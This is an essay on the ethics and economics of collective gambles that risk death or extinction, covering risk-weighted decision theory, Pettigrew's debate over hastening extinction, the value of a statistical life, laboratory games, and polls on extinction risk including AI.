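Two people could agree about every number in the nuclear example, including the value of later generations, and still choose different policies because one cares more about avoiding the worst case. Lara Buchak's risk-weighted rule allows this disagreement, but expected utility theory doesn't. When people risk only their own lives, each can follow their own attitude to risk. But a shared gamble goes ahead for everyone or for no one, so somebody has to decide whose attitude to use.

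### Risk-weighted expected utility

Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, explains the rule with a choice between jobs. Someone has a dull, stable job with a utility of 4 and could leave it for a start-up. The start-up is worth at least 1 whatever happens. It has an 80% chance of being worth at least 4, a 30% chance of being worth at least 6 and a 1% chance of being worth 7. We can find its expected utility by starting from the worst outcome and adding each improvement multiplied by its probability:

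1 + 0.8 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.01 × 1 = 4.01.

Buchak's rule replaces each probability with a weight that depends on the person's attitude to risk. If u₁ is the utility of the worst outcome and uₙ that of the best, then

REU = u₁ + r(P₂) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(P₃) × (u₃ − u₂) + … + r(Pₙ) × (uₙ − uₙ₋₁),

where P₂ is the probability of an outcome at least as good as the second worst, and so on. The risk function r rises from 0 to 1 as the probability does. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², the start-up is worth only 3.10 and the person should keep the old job. If r(p) = √p, it is worth 4.88 and they should leave.

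The running example has only two outcomes, death at 0 and a win at 100, so the gamble is worth 100 × r(1 − p), where p is the risk of death. With r(x) = x², it is worth taking if 100 × (1 − p)² is at least 60. The highest acceptable risk of death therefore falls from 40% to 22.5%, although the utilities are unchanged.

Buchak thinks that almost any rising risk function is rational, in the sense of being coherent, but that some are unreasonable. Someone who never leaves home because they might have a car accident is coherent but gives the worst case too much importance. According to Mogensen, Buchak thinks the most cautious reasonable person cares roughly five times as much about the worse half of the possible outcomes as about the better half. A risk function of about p^2.6 gives this ratio.

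| Risk function | Threshold with no legacy | Collective threshold with a legacy of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| √p | 64% | 36% |
| p (expected utility) | 40% | 20% |
| p^1.5 | 29% | 14% |
| p² | 22.5% | 11% |
| p^2.6 | 18% | 8% |

Reasonable caution lowers these thresholds by a factor of two or three, much less than a large legacy can. When the risk of losing is small, squaring the probability of winning has about the same effect as doubling the risk, so a threshold of 1% falls to about 0.5%. To lower the 40% threshold to Compton's three in a million by caution alone, we would need to raise the probability of winning to a power of about 170,000.

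### The case for a cautious default

Buchak asks what you should do for an acquaintance with a sore shoulder who is equally likely to have a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would greatly relieve a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice would do nothing for a spasm and slightly ease a pulled muscle. You could reasonably choose either for yourself. But if you don't know how your acquaintance feels about risk, Buchak thinks you should choose ice, even if you would prefer heat in their place. Heat would be acceptable only if a pulled muscle were very unlikely.

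Buchak concludes that we should choose for other people as they would choose for themselves if we know their attitude to risk, and otherwise use the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. Nobody could then fault us for taking too great a risk on their behalf. If most people prefer chocolate ice cream, that is a reason to buy chocolate for someone whose taste you don't know, but she thinks that most people's willingness to accept a risk is not enough to justify taking it for someone else if a sizeable minority would refuse it. *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (Buchak 2019) applies this reasoning to climate policy, where many of the people affected are not yet born and we cannot know their attitudes.

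If we applied the default to the running example, the collective threshold would be about 18%, even if most people would accept 40%. At a risk of 25%, someone who maximises expected utility would gain 15 from the gamble, and could complain that the default denies them this gain. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, ask why we should give this complaint less weight than that of someone who thinks the gamble too risky. They suggest that an average of the reasonable attitudes would be more even-handed.

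Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, also thinks the default goes too far, because it would rule out a risk if there were even a one-in-a-million chance that someone would refuse it. He prefers to count everyone's attitude but give extra weight to the cautious. In his example, eight climbers are roped together, and the leader must decide whether to go on to the summit or turn back. If she falls, she will pull the others down and badly injure them. She can't consult them, but she knows that five would go on and three would turn back. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back.

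One way to apply Pettigrew's view is to average the climbers' risk functions. Suppose the five maximise expected utility, the three square probabilities, and they all face the gamble in the running example. With equal weights, the group's threshold is 32%. If each cautious climber counts double, it falls to 29%, so the group would refuse a 30% risk that it would accept with equal weights. Pettigrew doesn't say how much extra weight the cautious should get, and he accepts that a government may build nuclear power stations over the objections of a very cautious few.

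### Choosing without knowing who you will be

Buchak mainly uses the default to decide how to share benefits between rich and poor. Like Harsanyi, she imagines people choosing a policy behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing which member of society they will be. If they maximise expected utility, they choose the policy with the highest average utility, whereas a cautious attitude leads them to give more weight to the worse off.

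If we extend this method to uncertain policies, the certain death of a random tenth of humanity comes out exactly as bad as a one-in-ten chance that everyone dies, as it does under Harsanyi's sum. With r(p) = p² and lives worth 60, both score 60 × 0.9² = 48.6 instead of their expected value of 54. Greater caution lowers both scores equally, so it gives no reason to think the risk of extinction is worse than the certain deaths.

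The method is also controversial. Weithman's *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance* (2025) rejects the assumption that people should reason as if they had an equal chance of being anyone. Jacob Nebel's *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance* (2020) argues that extending the method to uncertain policies can lead us to overrule preferences that everyone shares, and even to choose a distribution that is certain to be worse.

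### When caution favours extinction

In the examples so far, the worst outcome has been death or extinction. If some futures are worse than extinction, caution can be a reason to prefer extinction. Suppose humanity's future will be either wonderful, with a value of 100, or terrible, with a value of −100, and extinction has a value of 0. Someone who maximises expected utility should prefer survival if the wonderful future has more than a 50% chance, while someone who squares the probability of the better outcome should require more than about 71%.

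Pettigrew uses this reasoning to challenge longtermists, who think securing a long and good future for humanity is among the most urgent priorities. He imagines two charities. The Happy Future Fund lowers the risk of extinction by one in 100,000, and the Quiet End Foundation raises it painlessly by the same amount. In either case, the probabilities of the other futures change in proportion. The table gives his assumptions and the weights that follow if r(p) = p^1.5. The unit of utility is one year of extraordinarily happy life.

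| Future | Utility | Probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10^19 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |
| Long but mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10^11 | about 99% | 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10^4 | 1 in 100 | 1.5% |
| Long and miserable | −10^19 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 6.7 million |

A donation to the Happy Future Fund raises expected utility by about a billion happy years. But with these weights, the Quiet End Foundation is the better choice, and doing nothing is better than giving to the Happy Future Fund. Pettigrew considers this attitude only moderately cautious. A birdwatcher with the same attitude would accept seeing about 35 new species for certain instead of an even chance of seeing 100 or none.

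The argument depends on how the risk function changes the weights. The happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one but gets only about a fifth of the weight, mostly because its own weight shrinks. The function divides the one-in-100,000 probability of the best outcome by about 316, but multiplies the tiny probability of the worst outcome by only 1.5. If the happy future had a one-in-ten chance instead, its weight would be about 200,000 times that of the miserable future. Even a chance of one in 40,000 would put the Happy Future Fund ahead. Pettigrew's argument is therefore a serious problem for someone who wants to save humanity for the sake of a very small chance of an astronomically good future, but much less of a problem for someone who thinks a good future is fairly likely.

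Pettigrew's conclusion holds whatever the probability of extinction. With r(p) = p^1.5, it fails if art, science and other goods make the happy future more than about 2.5 times as valuable, though a more cautious attitude to risk makes it harder to overturn. He also argues that even people who are not cautious should support the Quiet End Foundation, because they should give extra weight to the cautious people their choice affects. He isn't sure what to make of this. Many readers will conclude that a premise must be wrong, and he doesn't say they are mistaken.

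### The reply in The Monist

*The Monist* published the paper in 2024 with the reply by Kowalczyk and Venkatesh. They think a simpler principle explains the climbing example, namely that the leader should not expose people to a serious risk of harm without their consent. This principle also lets a surgeon perform a risky but worthwhile operation on a consenting patient whose attitude to risk the surgeon doesn't know. Pettigrew's rule seems to forbid the operation, because the patient may well be cautious.

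They also doubt that hastening extinction is a good way to prevent a miserable future. Whatever our attitude to risk, it is better to shift a given amount of probability from miserable futures to good or middling ones than to extinction. Working against totalitarianism or war might make these better futures more likely. A peaceful end to humanity seems unachievable, since even the founder of the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement admits it would need everyone to comply. The more realistic methods, such as spreading powerful weapons, would make a miserable future more likely too.

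This is a good reply to the practical recommendation, but it doesn't show that a cautious person should prefer survival to a quick and painless extinction. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh accept that extinction sooner might be better than extinction later if those were the only options. The comparison matters for collective gambles that risk quick extinction, because caution can count against the alternative as well as the gamble. Suppose carrying on as now has a 5% chance of leading to a life worth −100 instead of 60, and taking the gamble would remove this danger. Someone who squares probabilities would then accept a 33% risk of death, compared with 22.5% without it.

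Kowalczyk and Venkatesh add a strange case involving our planet and another. There is a 70% chance that civilisations on both become utopias and a 30% chance that both become dystopias. Someone who squares probabilities would prefer extinction to this gamble on either planet. If humanity waits before ending itself, it has an even chance of developing the technology to stop civilisation from arising on the other planet as well. Waiting therefore seems better, but if each utopia is worth 100 and each dystopia −100, waiting scores −15.5 and ending humanity immediately scores −2. Waiting scores lower because it adds a middle outcome, in which both planets are empty, that takes more weight from the utopia than from the dystopia. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh leave open whether this is reason enough to abandon Buchak's rule.

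### Respecting people who may never exist

There are two ways to take a group's attitudes to risk into account, and Mogensen points out that they can give different answers even when everyone has the same attitude. The first, which Pettigrew uses, is to combine the attitudes into one risk function and apply it to the group's total welfare. The second is to work out how good the gamble is for each person, using that person's own attitude, and then add up the results. This problem doesn't depend on whether extinction would be peaceful.

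Suppose Ann and Bob both square probabilities, and someone will draw one of 100 numbered tickets. The table shows their utilities under two options.

| Ticket drawn | Option E | Option F |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 89 | Ann 1, Bob 0 | Ann 1, Bob 0 |
| 90 to 99 | Ann 2, Bob 1 | Ann 1, Bob 2 |
| 100 | Ann 0, Bob 1 | Ann 1, Bob 0 |

Ann and Bob both prefer F to E. F is worth 1 to Ann and E is worth 0.990, while F is worth 0.020 to Bob and E is worth 0.012. But the total is the same under both options whichever ticket comes up, so Pettigrew's method treats them as equally good. If every outcome of E were very slightly better, the method would select E even though Ann and Bob would both still prefer F.

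Pettigrew replies that we need to justify only our choice of risk function to the people affected, and that the theory of what is good settles the rest. Mogensen finds this unconvincing. He thinks respecting Ann's and Bob's attitudes requires the second method, because we can hardly claim to respect their attitudes while ignoring what they both want. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think a similar case suggests that people's attitudes to risk are not a guide to what is in their interest, and so we have little reason to follow those attitudes unless we are acting as legal proxies or elected representatives.

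The second method fails if the gamble affects who will exist. As with Harsanyi's theorem, there is no answer to how good the gamble is for someone who exists in only some of its outcomes. Mogensen considers giving such people a welfare of 0 in the outcomes where they don't exist, but finds that as incredible as giving logic a temperature. He also considers grouping the outcomes by who exists in them, working out how good the gamble is for the members of each possible population, and then applying the risk function again to the results.

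This leads to absurd rankings. In one example with three equally likely outcomes, adding a person with a life worth living to one outcome lowers the gamble's score from 6.67 to 4.56. The new person makes the populations in two of the outcomes identical, so the method groups those outcomes and penalises the uncertainty within the group.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh describe a related problem for parents. A couple can have a child now, who will grow up cautious and have an even chance of a very happy or very unhappy life. Or they can wait and have a different child, who will grow up fond of risk and is certain to have a satisfactory life. Whichever child they have, their choice will be wrong according to that child's attitude to risk, because the cautious child would have favoured waiting and the bold child would have favoured the gamble.

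We could avoid these problems by considering only the attitudes of people who will exist whatever we choose. Mogensen thinks this is reasonable, but respect for attitudes to risk then gives us little guidance about the long-run future. It can still guide a collective gamble with respect to people now alive. The welfare of future people would have to be counted in some other way, such as through the legacy.

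### When the decider stands to gain more

These rules assume that whoever decides is trying to choose well for everyone, but the decider may also have a private interest. Suppose one person controls a collective gamble. Their life is worth 60 now, like everyone else's. A win would raise everyone else to 100 but would also make the decider rich and famous, raising them to 150. A loss would kill everyone. Leaving legacies aside, the decider's threshold is

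(150 − 60) / (150 − 0) = 60%,

while everyone else's is still 40%. At a risk of 50%, the decider's expected utility rises from 60 to 75, but everyone else's falls from 60 to 50.

The decider's own life is also at stake, but that only stops them from taking risks above 60%. If a shelter let them survive a loss with a life worth 30, their threshold would rise to 75%. If everyone has a legacy worth 100 that the loss would destroy and the win would leave unchanged, the thresholds fall to 36% for the decider and 20% for everyone else, so a large gap remains.

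A planner who adds up eight billion people's utilities would stay almost exactly at 40%, because one person's extra gain barely affects the total. A decision-maker who gave their own utility as much weight as the average of everyone else's would accept up to 52%.

If the gamble could kill only the decider, they would be free to take the 50% risk, at least if nobody depended on them. But they may not impose it on others who would lose by it. Even a 30% risk, which would raise everyone else's expected utility to 70, seems to need the agreement of those other people. A surgeon has to ask before operating, even if the patient would clearly be better off having the operation.

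Mogensen compares ignoring someone's attitude to risk with paternalism, in which we replace a person's judgement about their own good with ours. Paternalists usually claim to know better. If the decider admits that other people's attitudes are as reasonable as their own, overruling them is arguably even harder to justify.

### Majorities, compensation and unanimity

A vote would stop a decider from acting alone, but a majority can approve a gamble that does more harm than good. Suppose 60% of people have lives worth 60, the other 40% have lives worth 90, and winning the gamble would raise everyone to 100. With a 30% risk of death, the gamble gives everyone an expected utility of 70. The majority gains 10 each and votes in favour, while the minority loses 20 each, so average expected utility falls by 2. The old and the young might be divided in the same way.

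Governments impose risks on people who voted against those risks, as in Pettigrew's example of nuclear power stations. But most opponents of a power station would survive an accident and could then vote to close the others, whereas a collective gamble that ended in extinction would leave nobody to reverse the decision.

The majority might offer the minority compensation. At a 20% risk, someone whose life is worth 90 would need a win to make it worth 112.5 just to break even. If no life can be worth more than 100, no prize is large enough. The majority could instead pay before the gamble, but people close to the upper bound have little to gain from a payment, and it could never reach people who would have been born later.

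Unanimous consent would answer the objection for everyone now alive. It goes further than ex ante Pareto, which can establish that a gamble is better for everyone but not that anyone may go ahead without asking. In practice, though, requiring unanimity gives the decision to the person with the lowest threshold. Someone at 99 who would reach 100 after a win would hold everyone else to a 1% risk, and someone with nothing to gain would refuse any risk at all. If any one person can start the gamble alone, the highest threshold decides instead. Neither rule takes account of how much everyone else stands to gain or lose. Future people can't take part in either, so someone would need to represent their interests.

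### Refusing also imposes a risk

Requiring unanimous consent to a gamble assumes that declining it needs no one's consent. The forum essay *Rawls' veil of ignorance supports maximizing expected value* challenges this with a choice between an option that gives each of 500 people an 80% chance of survival and one that gives each of them 90%, but might kill them all. Someone who didn't know which of the 500 they would be should choose the second option. Choosing the first to avoid gambling with other people's lives exposes each of them to a greater risk of death.

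The same can be true of a whole civilisation. Suppose carrying on as now has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and an action would replace that danger with a single 5% risk. Nobody consented to the 10% risk either. If the action required unanimous consent, one person could keep eight billion others at twice the risk, and it would be unreasonable to give anyone that power.

This argument works only if the gamble replaces a danger that already exists. If carrying on is safe, refusing denies people the prize but doesn't threaten their lives. Refusing also usually leaves the option of taking the gamble later, with better information or wider agreement, whereas a loss is final. But people who die before the prize arrives miss out because of the wait.

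The decider with a private gain also has a reason to exaggerate the danger of carrying on. If other people believed that carrying on had a 10% chance of killing everyone, their threshold would rise from 40% to 46%, and they would accept a 45% risk that they would otherwise reject.

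## What people accept in wages, experiments and surveys

Anyone who wants to respect other people's attitudes to risk has to find out what they are. Economists study the pay workers accept for dangerous jobs, while psychologists use games and questionnaires. Nobody in these studies has faced a real collective gamble, so the evidence is indirect.

### The price of a small risk

Howard started from an assumed utility function and worked out a price of $2.43 per micromort. Economists who estimate the VSL usually start from prices. Suppose 10,000 workers each earn an extra $1,000 a year for a job that adds a one-in-10,000 annual risk of death. Together they receive $10 million, and on average one of them dies each year, so the VSL is

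$1,000 / 0.0001 = $10 million.

None of these workers has agreed to die for $10 million. Each has only accepted a small risk for $1,000.

Jobs differ in many ways besides danger, so economists use data on large numbers of workers to estimate how much more people earn in deadlier jobs when their education, experience and industry are similar. They can also estimate VSL from safety purchases. If a $50 smoke alarm lowers its owner's risk of death by one in 100,000, someone who buys it for that reason has a VSL of at least $5 million, while someone who knows about the reduction and declines has a lower VSL.

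Governments use the results to decide which safety measures are worth their cost. The US Department of Transportation values a statistical life at $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012, in its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which it updates for inflation and real incomes. That is $14.20 per micromort. At this rate, a three-in-a-million risk of death for each of 340 million Americans costs about $14.5 billion, whether they would die separately or all together.

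Several biases affect the wage estimates. People who mind danger least tend to take the dangerous jobs. If one worker would accept a one-in-10,000 risk for $500 and another would want $2,000, an employer can hire the first, and the wage data will reflect that worker's VSL of $5 million but not the second worker's $20 million. Workers may also misjudge the danger. If they take $1,000 for a risk they believe is one in 20,000, their own VSL is $20 million, but an estimate based on the official accident rate of one in 10,000 would be $10 million.

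Dangerous jobs are often dirty or noisy too, and an economist who overlooks this will count extra pay for dirt and noise as extra pay for danger. But highly skilled people can often find work that is both safer and better paid, which makes the extra pay for danger look smaller than it is. Journals may also be more willing to publish large, clear effects than small or negative ones, which would push up the average published estimate.

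### Why the price cannot be scaled up

At $10 million per expected death, removing a 10% risk to one person is worth $1 million. Someone who earns $50,000 a year would need 20 years' pay to remove the risk at that price, and might also refuse to accept the same risk for $1 million.

In the running example, the constant rate quickly fails as the risk grows. Here c now stands for everything the person will consume in the rest of their life, with its present level set to 1. Under both utility curves from the first section, a 1% rise in consumption adds about 0.4 to a present utility of 60, a rate of about 40 per unit of c. The VSL for small risks is therefore 60/40, or 1.5 times the person's remaining lifetime consumption. The table compares the payment implied by that rate with the rise in consumption needed to make up for the risk.

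| Risk of death | Constant VSL | Gamma = 1 | Gamma = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 10% | 15% | 18% | 20% |
| 30% | 45% | 90% | 180% |
| 40% | 60% | 172% | no rise is enough |

The two curves give almost the same price even at a risk of 1%, which is far higher than the risk most workers face in a year. We therefore can't use wage data to determine whether a person's utility has an upper bound.

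When people pay to avoid a risk, the constant rate is too high instead of too low, because they can't spend more than they have. With gamma at 2, the person would give up 13% of their lifetime consumption to remove a 10% risk of death, compared with the 15% implied by the constant rate. To escape certain death they would give up 60%, while the constant rate implies 150%.

### Whether heirs raise or lower the price

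For small risks, the value of a statistical life (VSL) is the utility a person would lose by dying, divided by the utility of an extra unit of money. A legacy that would survive them unharmed doesn't change either number, so it doesn't affect the VSL.

Dependent children can change both the loss from dying and the value of a dollar to the parent. If a parent's death would reduce the value of the legacy from 100 to 75, the loss from dying rises from 60 to 85, and the value of a statistical life (VSL) rises by 42%. But a parent can also spend extra wages on the children or leave money to them. If this makes each dollar worth 25% more to the parent, the VSL falls by a fifth. An estate or a life insurance policy lowers it further by reducing the heirs' loss. Overall, children could raise or lower the VSL.

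Job choices suggest that people with young children want more pay to accept a risk of death. The economists Thomas DeLeire and Helen Levy reported in 2004 that, among both American men and American women, single parents were the most averse to jobs with a high risk of death. This may be because they had the most to lose, but single parents may also choose jobs for other reasons, such as convenient hours.

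Some research also suggests that parents would pay more to protect a child than to protect themselves. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission relied on such research when it proposed to double the VSL for children, according to a comment by Lisa Robinson of Harvard in the Federal Register (2026). The economist W. Kip Viscusi objected that there was "no sound rationale" for the commission's approach. PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth* reports that the commission issued the guidance in 2024 but withdrew it in February 2026 and returned to one value for all ages.

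If doubling is roughly right, a parent whose own life is worth 60 values each child's life at 120. Suppose the parent has two children and no other legacy, and faces a gamble that will either kill all three or raise the value of the parent's life to 100 and leave the children's unchanged. The threshold is then 40/340, or about 12%, compared with 40% if only the parent could die.

Wages don't reveal this difference, because a worker's children survive when the worker dies on the job. Someone with a legacy worth 3,900 and someone with none may accept the same pay for the same dangerous job, even though their thresholds for a collective gamble are 1% and 40% respectively.

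### Mortality, extinction and impatience

Heirs also affect how much people care about the future. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, compare two reasons for preferring benefits now to benefits later, a person's yearly risk of death (m) and the yearly risk of human extinction (M). Someone who cares only about themselves values a benefit next year at (1 − m)(1 − M) times the same benefit today. The two risks matter equally to them, since either would stop them from enjoying the benefit.

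The head of a family who cares about descendants as much as about themselves uses a different factor, which is 1 − M if births exactly replace deaths, because only extinction would then leave nobody to enjoy the benefit. The table gives the present value of a benefit that arrives in 100 years.

| Yearly risks | Selfish person | Head of a family |
|---|---|---|
| Death 1%, extinction 0.1% | 33% | 90% |
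| Death 2%, extinction 0.1% | 12% | 90% |
| Death 1%, extinction 1% | 13% | 37% |

Growiec and Prettner also consider someone who values descendants only for the genes they share. A child inherits only half of a parent's genes, so one birth doesn't fully make up for one death, and the person's own mortality still matters somewhat.

They conclude that if people come to believe extinction is more likely, they will become less patient and invest less in preventing it. They make an exception for measures that people expect to work, but this exception is broad. Suppose humanity faces a yearly extinction risk of 0.1% that nobody can remove. Removing an additional yearly risk of 0.1% would raise humanity's expected future from 500 years to 1,000, while removing an additional 1% would raise it from about 90 years to 1,000. Completely removing a danger is therefore worth more when the danger is larger.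 The paradox is more convincing for measures that remove only a small part of the danger, because the remaining danger still shortens the future they protect.

Growiec and Prettner do not test their theory on people. The effect on discount rates is probably small at the levels of extinction risk most people believe in. In *Beliefs about the end of humanity*, which covers five studies with 2,147 participants in the United States and China, the median American estimate of the chance of extinction this century was 5%. Spread evenly, that is about 0.05% a year. Growiec and Prettner cite an average discount rate of 33% a year in experiments and rates of around 5% in economic models, so an extra 0.05 percentage points would be hard to detect.

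### Groups and people who choose for others

Laboratory experiments can compare private risks with shared ones directly, though only for small stakes. In a study published in 2008, the economists Robert Shupp and Arlington Williams asked individuals and groups of three how much they would pay for lottery tickets with different chances of winning a cash prize. The groups' answers varied less than the individuals'. On average, groups were more cautious than individuals when the chance of winning was low but less cautious when it was high.

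A gamble with a small risk of extinction has a high chance of winning, so this result gives no reason to expect groups to be especially careful about it. But the groups had only a few dollars at stake, and their members could talk and agree. In a collective gamble, most of the people at risk have no part in the discussion.

Other experiments ask people to choose on someone else's behalf. In a 2020 meta-analysis of such experiments, Evan Polman and Kaiyang Wu found that people took slightly more risk for others than for themselves, although the results differed between kinds of decision. People therefore don't consistently follow Buchak's advice to be cautious on behalf of strangers. The advice may still be right, since people with nothing to lose themselves may be careless with a stranger's money.

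### Games with an extinction event

Maier, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Introducing the Extinction Gambling Task*, designed a game in which players choose between two lotteries in each of 100 rounds. The safe lottery has an even chance of paying 1p or nothing. The risky one has a 47.5% chance of paying 10p, a 47.5% chance of paying nothing and a 5% chance of "extinction", after which the player can't win anything more. In the final sample of 157 people, the 90 in the "Keep" condition kept their earlier winnings after extinction, while the 67 in the "Lose" condition lost them.

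A risky choice earns 4.75p on average and a safe one earns 0.5p, so taking the risk gains 4.25p but has a 5% chance of losing everything at stake. Taking the risk therefore increases expected winnings only if the amount at stake is below roughly 4.25p/0.05 = 85p.

In the Keep condition, only future winnings are at stake, and these shrink as the game goes on. The best plan is to play safe for 56 rounds and take the risk in the remaining 44. In the Lose condition, past winnings are at stake too, so the best plan is to gamble at the start, when there is little to lose, and become more careful after a few wins.

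Players broadly followed both patterns. Halfway through the game, they chose the risky lottery an estimated 47% of the time in the Keep condition, but only 10% of the time in the Lose condition. In the Keep condition, 23% survived to the end, compared with 10% under the best plan, so players were more cautious than they needed to be. In the Lose condition, 57% survived, compared with 67% under the best plan, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

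The two conditions resemble a death that leaves a legacy and an extinction that doesn't, and players took less risk when they could lose everything. This suggests people can recognise the difference without being told what to do about it. But even a player who followed the best plan in the Keep condition could expect to win only about £1.13. Players also had 20 practice rounds and knew the exact probabilities, whereas a civilisation usually has to guess the risk and can't practise.

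Maier and colleagues also discuss an earlier experiment by Perfors and Van Dam, in which a rare event wiped out a player's winnings but the player could keep playing. When only the riskier lottery could cause the event, people avoided that lottery even if it was the better choice, but when both could, they preferred the riskier one even if it was the worse choice. Their caution therefore depended on whether a safe alternative was available. This matters for collective gambles because continuing as we are may be dangerous too.

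People seem to do worse when they have to decide how much to spend on safety. In the game in *People Missallocate Risk-Reduction Investments in Decisions Under Extinction Risk*, each of 100 rounds carried a 2.5%, 5% or 10% risk of losing everything, and each 2p a player paid halved the risk. If £1 is at stake, the first 2p spent on a 10% risk saves an expected 5p and the second saves 2.5p, but a third would save only 1.25p, so the player should stop after two. For a 2.5% risk, even the first payment saves only 1.25p, so the player should pay nothing. Players spent too much on small risks and too little on larger ones, and went extinct more often than they would have with the best strategy.

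In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (2025), Elga, Zhu and Griffiths asked 2,072 participants to divide resources between several threats to give humanity the best chance of surviving all of them. If humanity has a 50% chance of surviving one threat and a 90% chance of surviving another, its chance of surviving both is 0.5 × 0.9 = 45%. Adding five percentage points to the 50% raises the total to 49.5%, but adding them to the 90% raises it only to 47.5%. If both improvements take the same resources, the more dangerous threat should get them first. Participants gave too little to the more dangerous threats, even when Elga and colleagues described the problem in terms of the chance of survival.

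These are mistakes in pursuing a goal the researchers set. If people make similar mistakes outside the laboratory, the risks they accept may not reflect how much they care about survival.

### How bad people think extinction is

Surveys can ask about humanity instead of pennies, but respondents have nothing at stake in their answers. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested Parfit's comparison with a first catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity instead of 99%. Most people ranked no catastrophe as the best outcome and the death of everyone as the worst. The researchers then asked this majority whether the step from no catastrophe to 80% dead or the step from 80% dead to everyone dead was worse. They counted anyone who chose the second step as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

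They put the question to 1,251 British adults, 855 American adults and 196 Oxford students, and randomly assigned people to different versions of it. The table gives the share who found extinction uniquely bad.

| Version of the question | British adults | American adults | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe kills people | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Catastrophe kills zebras | 44% | 35% | not asked |
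| Catastrophe sterilises people | 47% | 29% | not asked |
| Reminder about the long-term future | 50% | 39% | not asked |
| Survivors go on to a long, very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate deaths and tend to overlook the future. The higher figures for zebras and sterilisation support this, since both versions draw attention away from human deaths, but the sterilisation effect was not statistically significant in the American sample.

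We can roughly translate the answers into the running example. If each life is worth 60, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people causes an average loss of 48 per person, and killing the remaining 20% adds another 12. The second step is worse only if the future that extinction destroys is worth more than 36 per person. For someone who values that future at less than 36 and treats it as their whole legacy, the highest risk they should accept in a collective gamble is at least 40/136, or 29%.

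These answers don't show that most people would accept such a risk. A short reminder about the future roughly doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad, so the first answers probably didn't reflect settled values. In a separate sample of 183 Americans, 78% called human extinction bad, and the average rating of the need to prevent it was 6.0 out of 7. They also thought funding work to reduce the risk was somewhat more important than funding other areas of government, such as education and health care.

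Participants in *Beliefs about the end of humanity* also thought that society should spend far more on preventing extinction. But they said the risk would have to be around 30% before prevention became the highest priority, according to the abstract of an earlier version on the blog Ethical Psychology. This figure is not a risk threshold in the sense used here, because someone might think that war or poverty deserves more attention than a 5% risk of extinction and still refuse to accept an added 1% risk in return for higher incomes.

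### Polls about benefits and extinction

Recent polls come closer to the threshold by asking about artificial intelligence (AI), which some people expect to bring both great benefits and a risk of extinction. In Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a poll of 2,000 American adults, 58% said that ending disease, ageing and death was a good reason to develop AI far more capable than humans, and 66% said that possible human extinction was a good reason not to. These figures add up to 124%, so at least 24% of respondents accepted both reasons. The poll doesn't show which reason those people found stronger, or whether they would have changed their minds if the risk were one in a million instead of one in ten. The Future of Life Institute, which published the poll, campaigns for limits on advanced AI.

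The prize also has to be something people want. In *my hobby running deranged surveys*, an informal report on American online polls, 66% of respondents said they would choose to live forever in perfect health if they could change their minds later. Only 51% thought the world would be better if robots did all the unwanted work and everyone could live well, while 25% opposed this. Someone who sees no gain in such a world puts U(win) no higher than U(now), so they should refuse any risk of extinction to reach it. Only 6% thought building superintelligent AI was a good idea, and 75% thought it was a bad one. The polls had separate questions about the benefits and the technology, so the results don't show how much risk people would accept for either.

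The research firm Public First polled 2,064 American adults online for Politico in September 2026. According to *民调：大多数美国人认为人工智能毁灭人类的风险真实存在* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, 43% would accept the United States falling behind other countries in AI if that made the systems safer, while 37% would take the risk in order to lead. The poll also found that 48% wanted to pause development and 31% wanted to continue, figures that Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) reports as well. Another September poll found more support for slowing AI development than for stopping it, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026).

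The choice between safety and leadership is a real trade-off, but the survey gave no probability of extinction. Respondents also had to guess what would happen if their country fell behind. Some of the 37% may have been trying to reduce the risk, because they thought letting another country lead was more dangerous.

None of these results gives the highest chance of extinction that people would accept for a particular benefit. To find it, a pollster would need to state the prize, the probability of extinction and what happens if humanity turns down the gamble. For example, respondents could choose between a cure for all diseases now with a 1% risk of extinction and the same cure in 50 years with no risk. The pollster could then vary the 1% to find the level at which people change their answer.

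Even then, people might not act on their answers. In a 2026 poll of 3,008 registered voters, 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Some may think nothing can be done about the risk. Others may have said "likely" without believing it the way they believe that a job or a road is dangerous.

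## Economic models of higher income against extinction

None of those polls measures the highest risk of extinction that people would accept for a particular prize, but economists can calculate a figure. They choose a utility function that fits the prices people put on small risks of death, then apply it to a whole society. The result depends heavily on the function's shape when consumption is close to zero or many times today's level.

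### The value of a civilisation

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, considers the low end of consumption. He compares a society that pays to lower its risk of destruction with a person who pays to lower their risk of death, and replaces the value of a statistical life (VSL) with a "value of statistical civilization". He admits that the comparison may seem artificial but thinks the alternatives are worse.

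Suppose present consumption is 1, destruction has a utility of 0, and society would need extra consumption A to accept a small probability q of destruction. Then

(1 − q) × U(1 + A) = U(1).

When q is small, A/q is close to U(1)/U′(1), where U′(1) is the utility of an extra unit of consumption at the present level. Weitzman calls this ratio λ (lambda). It has the same formula as the VSL, with destruction in place of death.

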